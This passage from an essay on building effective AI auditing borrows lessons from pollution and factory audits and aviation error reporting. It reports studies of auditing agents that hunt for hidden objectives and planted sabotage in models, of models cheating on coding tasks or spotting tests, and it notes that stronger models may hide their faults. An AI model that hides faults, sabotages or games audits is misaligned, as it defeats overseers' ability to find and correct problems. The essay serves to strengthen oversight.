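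| Dust readings just below the limit in back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Some false reporting evidently continued, since auditors still placed far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks did.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

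Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so the experiment shows how quickly incentives can change what auditors report but is weaker evidence about how they learn.

The study also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time.

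AI developers could pay into a fund, and the oversight body could assign auditors and order duplicates of some audits. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Replication is already familiar to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, lists repeating a developer's own tests as something a third party can do.

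The Gujarat fee was almost twice the usual price, not counting the cost of the back-checks. AI developers would also worry that random assignment could give them an auditor who lacks the right skills or also works for a competitor, and that a duplicate audit would expose their secrets to a second team. The assigning body could draw only from auditors with suitable skills and no conflict of interest, and have the second team work on the developer's premises. In Illinois, central assignment would need the developers' agreement or a change in the law.

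Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy from Gujarat, where back-checks were physical measurements. A second opinion on an AI developer's safeguards is another judgement, and auditors paid to match it might write whatever they expected a colleague to write. It would be safer to link pay to finding planted faults, because the examiner knows the answer.

### Training and the choice of teams

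The best data on what makes an audit team effective come from factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported 6.5 violations per audit on average. The researchers compared audits of the same supplier by different teams:

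| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 2% more |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 7% more |
| A member had audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

Teams also reported more violations if their longest-serving member had more experience, though each extra year added less. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company reported roughly 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year, and that the gains stopped at around nine years. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

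These findings are correlations. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the best teams got the worst factories, and another statistical check gave similar results. But diligent auditors may choose to take more courses, and poor auditors may leave, which would make long service look more useful than it is. Nobody knew the true number of violations, so a team that reported more may have been stricter without being more accurate.

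The findings on gender may not apply to AI auditing. Auditors told the researchers that female factory workers spoke more openly to female auditors, but AI auditors spend more time on logs and test results than on interviews.

The results for experience suggest pairing every beginner with someone who has several years of practice. Nobody has that much practice in auditing frontier AI, so a team might combine an experienced financial or security auditor with a specialist in testing models. The result for repeat visits supports rotating auditors, but each new auditor has to learn how the developer works. Replacing half the team each year would be a reasonable compromise.

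Courses are cheap, but auditors who have taken five more of them find only about 10% more violations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) examines how AI assurance could become a profession, a process that usually includes training or certification and sometimes a code of conduct. Certifying people early could entrench bad methods, because nobody yet knows which methods work. Examining candidates on systems with planted faults would reduce that risk, because they could pass with any method that finds the faults.

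### Inspecting auditors early

According to DeFond and Lennox, stricter inspections improved Sarbanes-Oxley auditors' opinions, but these inspections began only in 2010. Equally strict inspections in 2005 would probably have brought the improvement sooner, though nobody can say whether it would have come a full five years earlier.

Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that checks can work quickly. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, where they had not experienced back-checks before. They had apparently realised that someone might check those readings too.

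An AI oversight body could inspect each auditor's first audit within weeks of it finishing. If the developer has kept a copy of the model, inspectors can rerun some of the auditor's tests as well as read the audit file. They could then publish the common mistakes without naming anyone, each with an example of better work. Brundage and colleagues recommend public assessments of audit quality, and want their proposed "auditor of auditors" to be able to revoke accreditation.

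If the oversight body doesn't name the auditors in its published findings, a developer's customers can't tell whether its auditor was among the bad ones. But new auditors who expect public embarrassment have more reason to fill their files with harmless paperwork. The body could withhold an auditor's name after a first failure and publish it after a second. It would also have to combine findings from several audits, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could easily guess which one a detailed example described.

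Inspectors would be hard to find, because the people qualified to inspect AI audits are mostly the people qualified to perform them.

### Sharing mistakes in confidence

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so people don't have to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can punish them. NASA removes names and publishes the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

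Similarly, an AI auditor could report that a test in March missed a fault discovered in August, and explain why. Other auditors could then correct their own tests without first making the same mistake.

The system would need to pool near misses as well as known mistakes, because known mistakes are too rare. If 20 auditors each get one correction about every 37 years, together they get about one every two years. A near miss might be an auditor noticing just before signing that the developer had supplied the wrong version of a model.

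Lawyers would probably advise against taking part, because a client or bank could use a written admission in a lawsuit like the one Merrick Bank brought over the CardSystems audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for good-faith auditing if the auditor followed established good practice. A law could protect the admission and still let victims sue over the audit.

The scheme would need only a few staff, but its benefits are uncertain. Flying became safer for many reasons at once, so it is hard to know how much confidential reporting contributed. The number of reports also can't measure audit quality, since a rise may mean only that auditors have become more willing to admit mistakes.

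### Narrow claims first

Beginners could start with claims they can test directly and take on broader ones when their results justify it. For example, if a developer claims that its software records every action of its internal AI agents, an auditor can have the agents perform 1,000 known actions and count how many appear in the log. There is no such test for the broader claim that the agents are safe.

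An AI tool that is good at finding one kind of fault can be poor at finding another. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent with ordinary chat access found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but found another model's habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. If human auditors are similarly uneven, a general licence to audit AI would be misleading, and the oversight body should instead approve auditors for particular kinds of claim.

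It would need a lot of evidence to do so. If an auditor finds *n* planted faults of one kind without missing any, the highest miss rate *m* consistent with that result at 90% confidence is given by:

(1 − m)^n = 0.10

If an auditor finds ten faults in a row, the estimated upper limit on its miss rate is about 21%. Bringing that limit below 10% takes 22 in a row. No auditor could reach 22 for many kinds of fault in a year, so the body would have to combine the results of several auditors who use the same method.

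Brundage and colleagues give a good reason not to keep audits narrow for long. Risk can arise from how a developer's models, computers and management interact, so an auditor who checks each part separately may miss it. New York's bias audits show the danger of never widening a narrow regime, because the calculation is easy to check but covers little of what an applicant would want to know.

If audits start with a narrow scope, nobody gives assurance on the largest risks in the first years. Developers may also prefer to keep the scope narrow. The body should therefore set dates for widening it and require every report to list the risks that the auditor did not examine.

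### AI tools for auditors

AI agents can already perform parts of an audit, and unlike people they can play the same auditing game many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave an agent the hidden-objective game from 2025. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had used the same game while developing it. Another of their agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read many suspicious transcripts.

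Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on 56 models that had 14 kinds of planted behaviour between them:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Best additional tool (a second AI model that wrote varied prompts) | 58.0% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports. The scoring was generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and much stronger ones have since been released. Current tools may therefore do considerably better, though stronger models may also be better at hiding their faults.

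False alarms are also a problem. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor given a model with no planted fault recognized this only about half the time. Human auditors would have to investigate every false alarm.

The sabotage game run by Treutlein and colleagues shows why people are still needed. Their tool produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model and usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts. But its overall summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among many minor oddities. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Such a tool seems more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for reaching the conclusion.

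Test conversations written by AI can also look artificial, which makes it easier for a model to recognise a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code for audits of whether models cheat on coding tasks. Its transcripts were judged more realistic than real ones in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly. Such materials may not always improve realism. In one comparison in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), on whether a model would comply with harmful requests, transcripts scored slightly lower for realism when the auditor had real code (7.40 instead of 7.82).

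A more serious risk is that the tool and the audited model share blind spots, especially if the same company trained both. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, but the finding that language models agreed with one another about privacy policies more than with law students is a warning. An oversight body could test for shared blind spots with planted faults. Suppose two tools each miss 40% of the faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 16% of the faults will get past both (0.40 × 0.40). If 35% get past both, the second tool adds little, and the body should look for one that works differently.

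### A two-year programme for 20 auditors

Suppose an oversight body has approved 20 auditors, who each lead two audits a year, and a typical audit takes 30 working days. These invented numbers illustrate what a modest programme could measure.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-fault exercises per auditor | 4 | 4 |
| Real audits | 40 | 40 |
| Audits duplicated | 12 (30%) | 8 (20%) |
| Audit files inspected | 20, the first by each auditor | 10, chosen at random |
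| Permitted claims | Narrow ones that auditors can test | Wider where results allow |

In each exercise, an auditor spends three days on six small test systems. Four have one planted fault each and two have none. The faults are in models, logs or company records. Over two years, the 20 auditors together have 640 chances to find a fault and 320 chances to raise a false alarm.

The body needs to know whether scores rise because auditors improve or because the faults become easier to find. It can prepare two sets of systems for the first exercise, give each set to ten auditors, and have the two groups swap sets in the eighth exercise. Each set is then used once at the start and once at the end, so a difference in difficulty between them can't explain an improvement. The body has to keep the answers for both sets secret for two years, but it can explain the answers to the other six exercises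 within a week of each one.

If the auditors find 27 of 80 faults in the first exercise and 48 of 80 in the last, their success rate has risen from 34% to 60%. The margin of error on that improvement is about 13 percentage points, if the results are independent. The programme could therefore detect only a large improvement.

The body picks audits to duplicate at random after the first auditor has submitted a conclusion, and the second auditor works on a saved copy of the same model. If 16 of the 20 pairs agree, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. Comparing the auditors' conclusions on each requirement would provide more data, and a panel should find out why some pairs disagreed.

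The 80 ordinary audits take 2,400 working days. The exercises add 480 days and the duplicates 600, which is 45% more work, not counting inspections or building 48 test systems. A body with less money should probably cut the duplicates first, because the exercises give each auditor far more feedback per day.

The body would publish:

- after each exercise, the share of faults found, by kind, and the number of false alarms, with a full description of every fault it won't use again
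- every six months, the common mistakes from inspections and confidential reports, without names
- every year, the full table of agreements and disagreements in duplicate audits, with the panel's explanations
- after two years, the comparison between the first and last exercises, whatever it shows.

The body that approves auditors should not publish a ranking of individual auditors. If one auditor finds 10 of 16 faults in a year and another finds 7, the difference could easily be luck. But that body should name any auditor whose approval it restricts or withdraws.

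In the second year, the body could let auditors give assurance on a wider claim if together they had found at least 80% of the planted faults relevant to it. For other claims, they could describe what they examined but not give a conclusion.
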